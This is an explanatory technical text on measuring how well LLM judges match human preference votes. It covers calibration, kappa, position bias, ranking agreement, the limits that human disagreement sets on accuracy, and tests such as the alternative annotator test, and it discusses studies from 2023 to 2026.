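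A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it turns out to be right. Among all the comparisons where it gives its choice 60%, that choice should win the vote 60% of the time. To check this, a developer groups the comparisons by the judge's stated probability, as in this invented test:

| Stated probability | Comparisons | Choice won the vote | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 118 | 59% |
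| 75% | 200 | 136 | 68% |
| 95% | 100 | 80 | 80% |

This judge is well calibrated at low confidence and overconfident at high confidence. The expected calibration error is the average gap between the stated probability and the actual share, weighted by the number of comparisons. Here the gaps are 1, 7 and 15 points, and the weighted average is 6.2 points.

Overconfidence of this kind is fairly easy to correct. The developer can replace 95% with 80% wherever it appears, which lowers the log loss without changing any verdicts. But good calibration alone doesn't make a judge useful. When the order of the responses is random, a judge that always answers 50% is perfectly calibrated but can't predict which response people will prefer. On the other hand, 60% may be the best possible answer if people would split 60 to 40.

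Norman and colleagues didn't measure calibration, because most of the providers in their study don't give access to the probabilities.

### Reliability and validity

A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. Norman and colleagues examined both in judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. Their 118 test runs produced about 541,000 judgments on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench. They measured the judges' agreement with the labels, their stability over three to five repeated runs, and their position bias when the two responses swapped places. They set the temperature to 0 and turned off or limited the models' built-in reasoning where they could, so the results may not apply to judges that reason at length.

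Norman and colleagues' most prominent result is a gap on MT-Bench between kappa and what they call exact match, the agreement rate after dropping comparisons where the human label is a tie. Exact match was 34 to 41 points higher than kappa for every judge. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, had an exact match of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.51. They conclude that raw agreement greatly overstates how well judges can tell good responses from bad ones.

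Kappa is always below the agreement rate unless agreement is perfect or chance agreement is zero. When two labels are evenly split, the gap between kappa and the agreement rate equals the judge's error rate. On RewardBench the gap averaged about 10 points, which mostly means that the judges were wrong about 10% of the time.

The much larger gap on MT-Bench most likely arises because Norman and colleagues' kappa includes tied votes and their exact-match agreement rate doesn't. Chance agreement alone doesn't explain it. They put chance agreement at about one third, since the labels are A, B and tie. At that level, an agreement rate of 85% would give a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Handling ties in the same two ways in the invented tie example gives an agreement rate of 75% and a kappa of 0.42, a gap of 33 points from one set of verdicts. The gap is therefore a good reason to distrust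 agreement rates that leave out ties, but weaker evidence that the judges' matches with people are due to chance.

Their result on consistency is more convincing. Alibaba's Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge in the study, scoring 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts in every run. It also had the worst position bias. Every pair was shown in both orders, so an unbiased judge that gives no ties would pick position A half the time. Qwen's share was 19 points away from that. Its kappa on JudgeBench was the third lowest of the 21 judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash also combined high repeatability (0.988) with position bias, though its bias was smaller, at 12.5 points.

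The temperature of 0 accounts for some of this repeatability, but a judge that always picks A would be perfectly repeatable in any setup, and it would match about half the votes. Swapping the order of the responses would reveal that bias, but not the bias of a judge that always picks the longer response, because its verdict is the same in every run and in both orders. Only a comparison with people's votes can show whether they also prefer longer responses.

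Norman and colleagues recommend that developers repeat each judgment at least three times, test both orders of the two responses, use at least two different test sets, and treat kappa or Krippendorff's alpha as the main result. Using kappa or alpha matters most when some labels are more common than others.

### How a judge that is often wrong can rank models well

All of these scores concern single comparisons. A ranking of models also depends on which models the judge's errors favor.

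Suppose people prefer model X to model Y in 70% of comparisons, and the judge matches each vote with a probability of 70%, whichever model the person chose. The judge picks X when it correctly predicts a vote for X (0.7 × 0.7 = 49%) and when it wrongly predicts a vote for Y (0.3 × 0.3 = 9%). That gives X 58% of the verdicts, so X still wins, by a smaller margin. In general, if a is the judge's accuracy and w is X's share of the votes,

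X's share of the verdicts − ½ = (2a − 1) × (w − ½)

Random errors by the judge shrink the lead but don't reverse it, as long as the judge is right more than half the time. More comparisons make up for the smaller lead. The judge in this example puts X ahead about 79% of the time with 25 comparisons, 94% with 100 and 99.9% with 400.

The result changes if the errors favor one model. Suppose that, in a set of 100 votes, another judge correctly predicts all 30 votes for Y but only 40 of the 70 votes for X. Its agreement rate is also 70%, but it gives X only 40 wins and ranks Y first. Even a judge with 79% agreement would rank Y first if all 21 of its errors went against X. A judge with only 60% agreement but random errors would rank X first, given enough votes.

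Gera, Boni and colleagues (2024), in *JuStRank*, tested this distinction with 48 judges, counting each combination of a model and a scoring method as a separate judge. The judges scored the responses of 63 models to 500 prompts, and Gera and colleagues compared the resulting rankings with Arena's. They used Kendall's tau, which counts the pairs of models that two rankings put in the same order:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

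The best judge reached 0.83. Judges that did better on the single comparisons in RewardBench didn't always produce better rankings.

Gera and colleagues also found that some judges exaggerated the differences between models. Where people preferred the stronger model about 80% of the time, Llama-3.1-405B often preferred it more than 90% of the time. This doesn't lower tau, because the judge still ranks the models in the correct order. But a developer who used such a judge to estimate how many users would prefer a new model would overestimate the number.

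Han and Kim measured both kinds of agreement on the same 4,000 Arena comparisons, which involved nine models and five judges. They had predicted low agreement on single votes but stable rankings, with a median tau above 0.8. Agreement on single votes was low, as predicted, but the median tau was 0.67.

| Judge | Kappa on single votes | Tau for the ranking | Model pairs in the right order, of 36 |
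|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.89 | 34 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.20 | 0.67 | 30 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.05 | 0.17 | 21 |

Haiku behaves much like the judge with random errors. Its kappa is low, but 25 verdicts per pair were enough to identify the model people preferred in 22 of the 23 pairs where the vote split 60 to 40 or wider. On eight of those pairs, it took at least 50 human votes to do the same, so Haiku's verdicts were less noisy than individual votes.

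Luna behaves more like the biased judge. On 16 of the 23 pairs, it didn't reliably identify the preferred model at any sample size tested, up to 100 verdicts. The voters put Anthropic's models in the last three places, but Luna rated them far higher. Han and Kim ran Luna with reasoning turned off, which may account for some of this. They also note that nine models are too few for tau alone to separate random errors from systematic ones. The evidence for bias comes from which companies' models each judge preferred.

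An earlier paper, *Auto-Arena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), shows that a panel of judges can rank models much as Arena does even when the judges often disagree with each other. Language models debated in pairs, and a panel of five judges picked the winners. Before discussing the debates, two randomly chosen judges agreed on only 53% of them, yet the panel's ranking of nine models had a rank correlation of 0.88 with Arena's. After a round of discussion, agreement rose to 64% and the correlation to 0.92.

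Judges also get high ranking scores more easily when the models differ widely in quality. A judge needs little skill to rank a leading model above one from two years earlier, and every such pair ranked correctly raises tau. Developers more often have to choose between two similar versions of one model. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Progress Illusion* that the usual tests of judges differ substantially from this situation, and they test judges on pairs of models closer in capability.

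### Agreement between scores

When people and judges give scores instead of picking a winner, researchers often report a correlation, which measures whether two sets of scores rise and fall together. A judge that always scores responses one point higher than people do has a perfect correlation of 1, even though its scores never match theirs. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 judges and found that 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores. Of those, 27 also passed a second test, which used kappa to check whether they agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

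A constant difference of one point wouldn't affect a ranking, but other consistent errors can. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) proves that a judge that treats all models the same way can rank them correctly when only two scores are possible, but that this guarantee fails with three or more. For example, suppose all of model X's answers deserve a 2, while 40% of model Y's deserve a 1 and 60% deserve a 3. Y's average should be higher, at 2.2 against 2. A strict judge that marks every 3 down to a 2 gives Y an average of 1.6 and ranks X first, although it applies the same rule to both models.

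Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared people's scores with judges' scores for single responses and for whole models. The study's main aim was to test whether language models' descriptions of themselves in questionnaires match their behavior. To measure behavior, Contreras collected 2,500 responses from 25 models. Three judges (Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) rated the responses on a five-point scale for five traits, and no judge rated models from its own company. For 300 of the responses, 151 people also rated the same traits, producing 906 sets of ratings.

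For single responses, the correlation between people and judges ranged from 0.14 for deference (following instructions without offering one's own judgment) to 0.60 for guardedness (caution and refusals). When ratings were averaged for each model, the correlations ranged from 0.38 to 0.78, with the same two traits at the extremes. Most responses had only two or three human ratings, so one careless or unusual rater could change a response's score considerably. Each model's average used about 36 sets of ratings, which reduces the effect of any one rater.

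These correlations are for ratings of traits, not votes between two responses, so they don't carry over directly to preference prediction. They may also be somewhat high, because Contreras chose the 300 responses to cover low, middle and high judge scores, and a wider range tends to raise them. When the judges' averages covered all 2,500 responses, the correlation for guardedness fell from 0.78 to 0.63.

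Some differences between people and judges also remained after averaging. For verbosity, the correlation between people's and judges' averages was only 0.53. The judges were mostly rating length, while people meant something more by verbosity. The judges' averages had a correlation of 0.87 with the models' word counts, compared with 0.44 for people's.

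## Disagreement among people and the limit it sets

Two people who read the same two responses often choose differently, and no verdict can match both. An agreement rate treats each vote as the right answer, so some of a judge's misses are unavoidable. The number of unavoidable misses depends on how often people disagree and why they do.

### Why two people vote differently

Suppose three more people vote on the leap-year comparison. The first is in a hurry and clicks B without reading either response. The second finds the two responses nearly equal and votes A, but would have voted B on a different day. The third likes short answers and would vote A every time.

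Knowing the rater helps to predict only the vote that comes from a lasting taste. A rater's record may show that they click at random in a tenth of comparisons, but not which response they will click next. It may show that they waver over close calls, but not which way they lean today. A liking for short answers carries over to the next comparison, so a judge that knows about it can use it. (A rater who always clicks the left-hand response is predictable too, but that habit has nothing to do with the responses.)

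People can also disagree because they interpret the question differently. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) note in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* that rating criteria often have several valid interpretations. If "better" always means "more accurate" to one rater and "easier to use" to another, their disagreement is stable, like a difference in taste. But if each rater switches between the two meanings, their disagreement is as unpredictable as a change of mood.

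To separate lasting taste from other causes of disagreement directly, researchers can have the same person vote twice on the same comparison, far enough apart that they forget their first vote. Arena's records lack these repeat votes because its users keep writing new prompts and seeing new responses. Without repeat votes, researchers need a statistical model. *BayesJudge* (2026) describes one that estimates how divided opinion is on each comparison, how each rater tends to mislabel, and how much the order of the responses matters. The model assumes that each rater's pattern of errors stays the same, so a taste for short answers would probably show up as error or ambiguity.

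### Do Arena users have their own rankings?

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) looked for differences in taste among users in a public release of Arena votes covering 20 models. Only 115 of the 13,383 users had cast at least 25 votes. The paper ranked the models separately for each of these 115 users and compared each ranking with the overall one, leaving out models the user had never voted on.

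Gârbacea and colleagues calculated the rankings in two ways. With Elo, the chess rating system that adjusts both competitors' ratings after every result, the average correlation between personal and overall rankings was 0.43. With the Bradley–Terry model, the average was 0.04, close to zero, and 66 of the 115 users had correlations below 0.1. The researchers conclude that the overall leaderboard is misleading for most users.

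But personal rankings would differ from the overall ranking even if all 115 users had the same taste, because each is based on few votes. The users wrote 59 different prompts each on average, so at one vote per prompt, a typical user saw each model about six times. A model that everyone prefers 60% of the time has a 46% chance of winning three or fewer of six votes.

A rough calculation shows how far luck alone could lower the correlation. Suppose all users share the same taste, and the models' true win rates have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. Luck adds a standard deviation of about 20 points to a win rate based on six votes, and about 30 points for a user with only 25 votes in total, who sees each model two or three times. The expected correlation with the true ranking is roughly

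correlation ≈ spread / √(spread² + luck²)

which gives 0.60 for the user with 59 votes and 0.45 for the user with 25. The Elo average of 0.43 is only slightly lower, so it is weak evidence of different tastes. If the true spread were 20 points, the two figures would be 0.71 and 0.55, which would leave more room for taste.

The Bradley–Terry result is well below what this calculation predicts, but differences in taste can't explain the gap between 0.04 and 0.43, since both figures come from the same votes. Gârbacea and colleagues suggest that Bradley–Terry is more sensitive to individual preferences, while Elo averages them out. Bradley–Terry is also more sensitive to luck. Elo starts every model at the same rating, and a first win against an equal opponent adds only 16 points, so a model with two votes stays near the starting point. Bradley–Terry fits the strengths that make the votes most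 probable. If a model won both of its votes, a higher strength always makes those wins more probable, so its estimated strength has no upper limit. A few lucky wins can therefore put a weak model at the top of a personal ranking.

Differences between users may also come from their prompts. Someone who mostly asks about code may rank the models differently from someone who asks for stories, even if both would vote the same way on any given comparison. Gârbacea and colleagues found that the topics and style of a user's prompts helped to predict that user's ratings of the models. Using them reduced the error by 35% for Elo and 12% for Bradley–Terry, compared with predicting the average for everyone. They measured this on the same 18 users they had used to choose the design of their networks, which tends to make the result look better than it is.

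A better test would split each user's votes in half and rank the models from each half. If a user's two rankings resembled each other more than they resembled other users' rankings, the user would have stable preferences, or would at least be submitting similar kinds of prompts each time. Few users have cast enough votes for this test. After *PerSPL* (2026), a study of personalised reward models, removed ties from the Arena votes and set aside a fifth of each user's comparisons for testing, only 38 users had at least 25 comparisons left.

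### How often the best predictor can be right

Suppose two randomly chosen raters pick the same response in 81% of comparisons, which is about how often expert raters agreed on MT-Bench in 2023 with ties left out. Now imagine a perfect predictor that knows how the whole population would split on every comparison but nothing about the individual rater. It should always name the more popular response. If a share p of raters prefers that response, then

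chance of matching one vote = p

chance that two raters agree = p² + (1 − p)²

The 81% is an average over comparisons, and p can vary between them, so it doesn't determine how often the predictor is right. Two extreme cases give the limits on its accuracy.

In one case, people are unanimous on 62% of comparisons and split evenly on the other 38%. Two raters always agree on the unanimous comparisons and agree half the time on the rest, so they agree 62% + 19% = 81% of the time. The predictor matches every vote on the unanimous comparisons and half the votes on the rest, so it also matches 81% overall.

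In the other, every comparison splits in the same proportion. Solving p² + (1 − p)² = 0.81 gives p = 0.89, so the predictor matches 89% of votes. Carelessness alone could produce this pattern. If everyone had the same taste but clicked at random in 21% of comparisons, each comparison would split about 89 to 11.

All other cases fall in between. If a is the average agreement between two raters,

a ≤ best possible agreement with one vote ≤ ½ × (1 + √(2a − 1))

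The lower limit holds because p² + (1 − p)² is at most p when p is at least one half. For the upper limit, let d = 2p − 1 be the majority's lead. The predictor matches a vote with probability (1 + d)/2, and two raters agree with probability (1 + d²)/2. The average of d can't exceed the square root of the average of d², and the two are equal only when d is the same for every comparison.

| Two raters agree | Best predictor, lower limit | Best predictor, upper limit |
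|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 72% |
| 70% | 70% | 82% |
| 81% | 81% | 89% |
| 90% | 90% | 95% |

Researchers who collect several votes per comparison can tell which case their data is closer to. If each comparison gets five votes and agreement is 81%, 3–2 splits would make up about 24% of comparisons in the first case and 9% in the second.

A judge can match people more often than they match each other without judging any better than they do. If a biased coin lands heads about 89% of the time, someone who always says "heads" is right about 89% of the time, but two tosses match only about 81% of the time. A judge that picks the popular choice is like the person calling heads, while each rater's choice is like a toss because it includes some randomness or personal taste.

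Agreement between two people isn't a ceiling for a judge, although researchers often call it one. *Token Distribution versus Data Volume* (2026), a study of meeting summaries, uses the term when checking a judge against two annotators. It also found that, on items where both annotators agreed, 87% to 94% of the judge's errors came from accepting something they had rejected. Because the annotators agreed on these items, the errors are real mistakes by the judge rather than an effect of divided opinion.

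The limit also depends on who the raters are. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026) compared judges' scores with the average ratings of three experts and of five crowdworkers. Across the conditions tested, the correlation with the experts rose from 0.13 to 0.55, while the correlation with the crowdworkers stayed between 0.02 and 0.05, so a study with only crowdworkers would have missed the improvement.

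### When knowing the rater raises the limit

Suppose 60% of votes on a comparison go to A. This split can have several causes, and how much a personalised judge can gain depends heavily on the cause.

| How the 60–40 split arises | Same person votes the same way twice | Two people agree | Best prediction, rater unknown | Best prediction, rater known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone votes A 60% of the time | 52% | 52% | 60% | 60% |
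| Half vote A 90% of the time, half 30% | 70% | 52% | 60% | 80% |
| 60% always vote A, 40% always vote B | 100% | 52% | 60% | 100% |

Two people agree equally often in all three rows, so agreement between people doesn't show whether personal information would help. That depends on whether people agree with themselves more often than with others.

The limits for a perfect personalised judge come from the same formula, with the agreement rate *a* replaced by the rate at which people repeat their own votes. If two people agree 81% of the time and each person repeats 81% of their votes, personalising the judge doesn't raise the limit. If each person repeats 90%, the limit rises from between 81% and 89% to between 90% and 95%. A judge would need to know each rater's leanings on every comparison to reach that limit, and past votes provide only a small sample for learning a rater's lasting tastes.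 Raters who remember their first vote will also repeat it more often, which makes the limit look higher than it is.

### Scoring a held-out human the same way

Researchers often test a judge by collecting several votes on each comparison and scoring the judge against the majority. They then compare that score with how often two individual raters agree. The majority is easier for the judge to match than a single rater, because a majority vote cancels out some individual errors.

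Suppose each comparison has one response that each rater independently has an 80% chance of picking. Two raters then agree on 68% of comparisons, while a judge as good as a rater matches the majority vote of three raters on 74%. Comparing these figures makes the judge look six points better than a rater, although they are equally good.

*Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) compares an LLM judge's agreement with human annotators to the annotators' agreement with one another. Four annotators marked a chatbot's answers as correct, incorrect or erroneous, and pairs of annotators agreed 77.6% of the time. The judge matched the annotators' majority label on 82.9% of 35 answers. The paper concludes that the judge agrees with the annotators at least as closely as they agree with one another. However, a majority label is easier to match than a single annotator's label, and that alone could account for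 a lead of about five points.

A fair comparison scores a person against the same target as the judge. Researchers hold out one rater, score that person against the majority of the others, repeat this for every rater and average the results. In the invented example, the held-out human also scores 74%. Ideally, the judge and the held-out human are scored against the same number of raters, because a larger panel usually has a more stable majority.

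Another fair method compares the judge with each person separately instead of with the majority. *Judge's Verdict* did this in its kappa test, which 27 of 54 judges passed. Three experts each checked 1,994 answers against a reference answer, and their average kappa with each other was 0.801. Of the judges that passed, 23 were within the range expected of another expert, and four agreed with the experts more than the experts agreed with each other. The highest of those four scored 0.813, a lead of only 0.012. The task also involved scoring one answer at a time against a known solution, which leaves less room for taste than choosing between two responses.

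Even when the target is fair, a judge can agree with it often and still miss most cases of a rare label. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tested whether language models could replace people in checking pairs of sentences for a grammar test. On one set, the models agreed with the majority of held-out people 93.7% to 95.3% of the time, compared with 93.4% for a five-person panel. But only 5.5% of the pairs were faulty, so a checker that approved everything would score about 94.5%. The models found between 9% and 20% of the faulty pairs, while one person working alone found 47%.

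### Judges that seem to beat people on disputed items

Judges often go wrong where people disagree. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts* (2026), five annotators labelled each turn of a conversation, and all five agreed on only about a quarter of the turns. On a yes-or-no version of the task, the judge matched the most common label 80% of the time when three or four annotators had chosen it, and 75.5% when only two had.

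People's agreement with each other falls even more on such items, so a judge can seem better than a human rater. *When Agreement Hides Disagreement* (He, Shan and colleagues, 2026) examines how much of this advantage is real, using three sets of human ratings from software engineering. The largest has 1,163 short summaries of code, each with three ratings. Another has 400 commit messages, the notes programmers write to describe a change. Six raters scored how well each message explains what changed and why. The third has 124 pieces of code that nine students rated for readability. For each set, the paper compares the judge that did best in the original study with a held-out human rater.

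Agreement here is Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The pooled rating is the median of the human ratings.

| Ratings | Raters with each other | Held-out human with the other raters | Original judge with the pooled rating | Claude Opus 4.8 with the pooled rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java summaries, content | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.59 |
| Python summaries, content | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
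| Commit messages, what changed | 0.57 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| Commit messages, why | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Code readability | 0.23 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 |

In the last two rows, the original judge's score is higher than the raters' agreement with each other but not higher than the held-out human's score. The original judges scored below the held-out human on every criterion, though the difference was not significant for readability.

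He and colleagues then looked at the half of the commit messages on which raters disagreed most, where "why" scores differed by at least two points on a scale from 0 to 4. On those messages, GPT-4's agreement with the pooled rating was 0.63, while the raters' agreement with each other was 0.40. The held-out human reached 0.57, and against that score GPT-4's lead fell from 0.24 to 0.06, which was not statistically significant.

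Using a held-out human doesn't remove every unfair advantage, because researchers use the raters' own disagreement to pick the disputed items. Suppose two raters each choose the better response 80% of the time, with independent errors. When they disagree, one is right and the other is wrong, so each scores 50% on average on those comparisons. A third person with the same skill still scores 80% on them, but only because researchers didn't use that person's votes to select the comparisons, and a judge has the same advantage.

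He and colleagues used two controls for this. For the commit messages, they split the six raters into two groups of three and used one group's ratings to identify disputed messages and the other's for the scores. GPT-4's lead shrank to 0.03. The code summaries had too few raters to split, so they put a human in the judge's place and selected the items on which the other two raters disagreed. GPT-4-turbo had originally led the held-out human on disputed summaries by 0.43 in both Java and Python. The human in the judge's place led by 0.48 in Java and 0.39 in Python, while GPT-4-turbo led by only 0.26 and 0.30 on the same items.

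Newer models didn't change the overall result. He and colleagues also tested Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5 and two systems that combine ratings from several model-based judges. Each beat the original judge in at most four of nine comparisons. The main exception to the human lead was readability, where one of the combined systems, CodeVisionary, scored 0.52 against the held-out human's 0.40. CodeVisionary's lead became significant in a stricter check that compared both with the same eight raters.

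The raters here rated single items instead of voting between two responses, and three to nine programmers or students may not resemble the public, so the gaps may differ in size for preference prediction. But pooling votes and selecting disputed items would distort a comparison of votes in the same way.

### The alternative annotator test

A held-out human shows how a judge compares with people, but a developer still has to decide whether the judge is good enough to replace them. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned the comparison into a test with a yes-or-no answer. It needs at least three raters and works as follows:

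1. Leave out one rater. On each comparison that this rater voted on, find the share of the remaining raters who agree with the judge and the share who agree with the left-out rater.
2. Give the judge a point if its share is at least as high as the rater's, and give the rater a point if theirs is at least as high as the judge's. If the shares are equal, both get a point.
3. Average the points over all comparisons. Call the results ρ(judge) and ρ(rater).
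4. Use a paired t-test to check whether ρ(judge) is significantly greater than ρ(rater) − ε. The number ε is an allowance for the fact that the judge is cheaper.
5. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The share of raters the judge beats is its winning rate, and it passes if the rate is at least one half.

Suppose the raters vote A, A and B, and the judge picks A. If we leave out the third rater, the judge matches both remaining raters and the third rater matches neither, so only the judge gets a point. If we leave out the first rater, the judge and that rater each match one of the remaining two, so both get a point.

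Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts. This choice can change the result. Suppose that over 100 comparisons the judge gets a point on 80 and the left-out rater on 85. With an ε of 0.2, the judge beats the rater (p is about 0.006, before any correction). With an ε of 0.1, it doesn't (p is about 0.20), and it would need nearly 400 comparisons at the same rates to win. The judge can pass even though it agrees with the other raters slightly less often than the left-out rater does, because the test is meant to show whether it is a good enough replacement for its price.

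Calderon and colleagues tested six models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on ten datasets. At least one model passed on nine of them. Almost every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on ratings of news summaries without four demonstrations in the prompt. No model passed on the tenth dataset, MT-Bench, the only one in which people chose between two models' responses. GPT-4o matched the majority vote on MT-Bench 68% of the time but didn't beat any of the three expert raters.

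That failure is weak evidence about judges in general. The sample had 120 comparisons with about two votes each, so when the test left out one rater, usually only one other remained for comparison. High disagreement among raters makes the test harder to pass, because it is difficult to tell whether the judge or the left-out rater is closer to the rest. Judges have also improved since 2024.

### How many shared votes a test needs

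Calderon and colleagues recommend having people label 50 to 100 items. With the stricter ε of 0.1, judges that passed typically needed 100 to 150 items. But the same raters have to vote on a large shared set, whereas preference data usually come from many people who each contribute a few votes, and some datasets don't record who cast them.

Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026), in *AltRA-Test*, remove the need for shared raters, but not for several votes per comparison. Their test draws a random sample of comparisons and three human votes for each. It measures the agreement among these votes, then replaces one of the three with the judge's verdict and measures again. It repeats this with many random samples. The judge passes if agreement stays above a minimum in at least 95% of them. The allowed loss is a tenth of the human disagreement:

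allowed loss = 0.1 × (1 − human agreement)

If people have an alpha of 0.28, the allowed loss is 0.072, so agreement with the judge included can fall to about 0.21.

In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of the judges that were more accurate than people, and with 200 items it accepted 98%. It accepted fewer than 5% of the judges that were less accurate. Having each rater label only a few items made no material difference. A developer therefore needs three votes on each of about 100 comparisons, and all 300 votes can come from different people. Arena's usual records can't be used for either test, because each comparison has a single vote from the user who wrote the prompt.

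Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 real datasets, including recent models such as Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra. Judges passed in 35% of model-dataset pairs, and in 47% when each judge used its best prompting method. One image dataset also had known correct labels. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people on it, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

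Preferences are a difficult case for this test too. Human agreement was 0.28 on MultiPref, a set of preferences between texts, and replacing one person with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.33. On preferences between generated images, videos or speech clips, human agreement was only between 0.01 and 0.12. When people barely agree, the test allows a large drop in agreement but there is little agreement to lose, so a judge that answers at random can pass when human agreement is below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

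A judge can also pass by agreeing with the majority while failing among a smaller group. When Omar and colleagues pooled all the raters in a dataset about the safety of chatbot conversations, four judges passed. Only one of them, Gemma 3 12B, also passed in each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender and race. The other three failed among Latinx raters.

### Predicting how people split

Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge for their test always names the majority's choice. Such a judge would correctly identify the response most people prefer, but its verdict would be the same whether 55% or 95% of people preferred it. A developer who wants to know how many users will dislike a new model needs that percentage.

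Models are worse at predicting disagreement among people than at predicting the most common answer. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) compared the spread of human and model judgments about emotions in text, and found that models captured the labels but not the uncertainty. It also cites a 2026 study by Ni and colleagues, which found that language models generally struggle to predict human disagreement across several tasks. Neither result is about choosing between two responses, so it remains uncertain how badly LLM judges predict disagreement over preferences.

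Model outputs partly reflect disagreement among people. In *How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (2026), three annotators answered questions about court opinions, and models were less certain on the questions that divided the annotators. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that models also disagree more with each other on texts that divide people. Models could show both patterns and still predict the split among people poorly. For example, if a judge's confidence drops from 95% to 85% on a comparison where people split 55 to 45, the drop is in the right direction but far too small.

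Measuring how people split on one comparison takes many votes. If 60% of people prefer A, the share measured from ten votes has a standard error of 15 percentage points, and with 100 votes the standard error is still 5 points. Five votes have a 9% chance of all agreeing.

A developer with one vote per comparison can still use log loss to test the judge's probabilities over a whole dataset. Suppose people are unanimous on half of the comparisons and split 60 to 40 on the others. A judge that always gives the popular response 80% is perfectly calibrated but can't tell the two kinds of comparison apart, and its log loss is 0.50. A judge that gives 100% on the unanimous comparisons and 60% on the others has a log loss of 0.34.

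## How often judge verdicts match human votes

Published agreement rates between LLM judges and people range from about 50% to about 90%. The figure researchers quote most often, "over 80%", dates from 2023 and leaves out every comparison that either the judge or the human called a tie.

### The 2023 MT-Bench study

For *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, 58 people whom the researchers counted as experts, mostly graduate students, voted on responses to MT-Bench's 80 two-part questions. The responses came from six models, from GPT-4 down to LLaMA-13B, which had no training as a chat assistant. GPT-4 also judged the responses, and the researchers recorded a tie if its verdict changed when the order of the responses was swapped. They then had GPT-4 judge about 3,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, where the public votes.

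| Who agrees with whom | With ties | Without ties |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and an expert, first questions | 66% | 85% |
| Two experts, first questions | 63% | 81% |
| GPT-4 and an expert, second questions | 66% | 85% |
| Two experts, second questions | 67% | 82% |
| GPT-4 and an Arena voter | 64% | 87% |

On the first questions, excluding ties reduced the number of comparisons between GPT-4's verdicts and an expert's from 1,343 to 859. The percentages imply that GPT-4 and the expert both called a tie in about a third of the 484 excluded comparisons, and that only one of them did in the rest.

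Leaving out ties also makes weaker judges look almost as good as GPT-4. Without ties, Anthropic's first Claude model matched 84% of Arena votes and GPT-4 matched 87%. With ties, the figures were 53% and 64%. Claude changed its verdict so often when the two responses switched order that its 84% covers only 48% of the comparisons, while GPT-4's 87% covers 63%.

The paper's abstract reports "over 80% agreement, the same level of agreement between humans" and doesn't mention that this figure excludes ties. The 66% figure, which includes them, appears only in the tables, which is probably why later papers repeat the higher one without mentioning ties. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth*, from October 2026, still cites "over 80% agreement with human preferences on general chat tasks". The comparison with human agreement holds fairly well with or without ties, because excluding them raises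 agreement about equally for GPT-4 and the experts. But a developer who expects a judge to match 80% of all votes will overestimate its agreement with people.

Agreement was also higher because some of the models differed widely in quality. With ties excluded, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 70% of the time when two models were closely matched and nearly 100% of the time when one was far better. A developer choosing between two versions of the same model would probably see agreement closer to 70%.

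Judges have improved a great deal since 2023, but their MT-Bench results barely show it. In 2026 tests by Norman and colleagues, Gemini 3.1 Pro matched 84.9% of MT-Bench votes, excluding tied votes, about the same as GPT-4 three years earlier. GPT-4 already matched between 81% and 89%, and the limit set by the experts' own disagreement falls within that range.

### PRIMEAPE's accuracy and macro-F1

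For PRIMEAPE, a more demanding test of judges, Mikhailov and colleagues took 125 English instructions, translated 20 of them into French, Spanish, Urdu, Hindi, Norwegian and Yoruba, and had five models respond to each. One annotator compared every possible pair of responses to an instruction on relevance, naturalness, truthfulness, safety and overall quality, choosing A, B or a tie for each. Twelve judges answered the same five questions. The paper is from November 2026, but its strongest judges, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, date from 2025.

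| Predictor | Accuracy, all criteria | Macro-F1, all criteria | Macro-F1, overall quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.8% | 49.4 | 49.1 |
| GPT-5 | 65.6% | 46.8 | 49.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.0% | 44.3 | 47.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 60.4% | 46.5 | 51.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 27.8% | 24.2 | 35.4 |
| Majority vote of the top five judges | 68.2% | 48.9 | 49.8 |
| Always the most common label | 66.0% | 28.3 | 22.9 |

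(Macro-F1 here runs from 0 to 100.)

The best judge's accuracy is less than three points higher than that of a predictor that reads neither the prompt nor the responses, and the other eleven judges are less accurate than that predictor. On the same verdicts, the best judge's macro-F1 is 21 points higher than the predictor's. Ties explain most of the difference between the two gaps.

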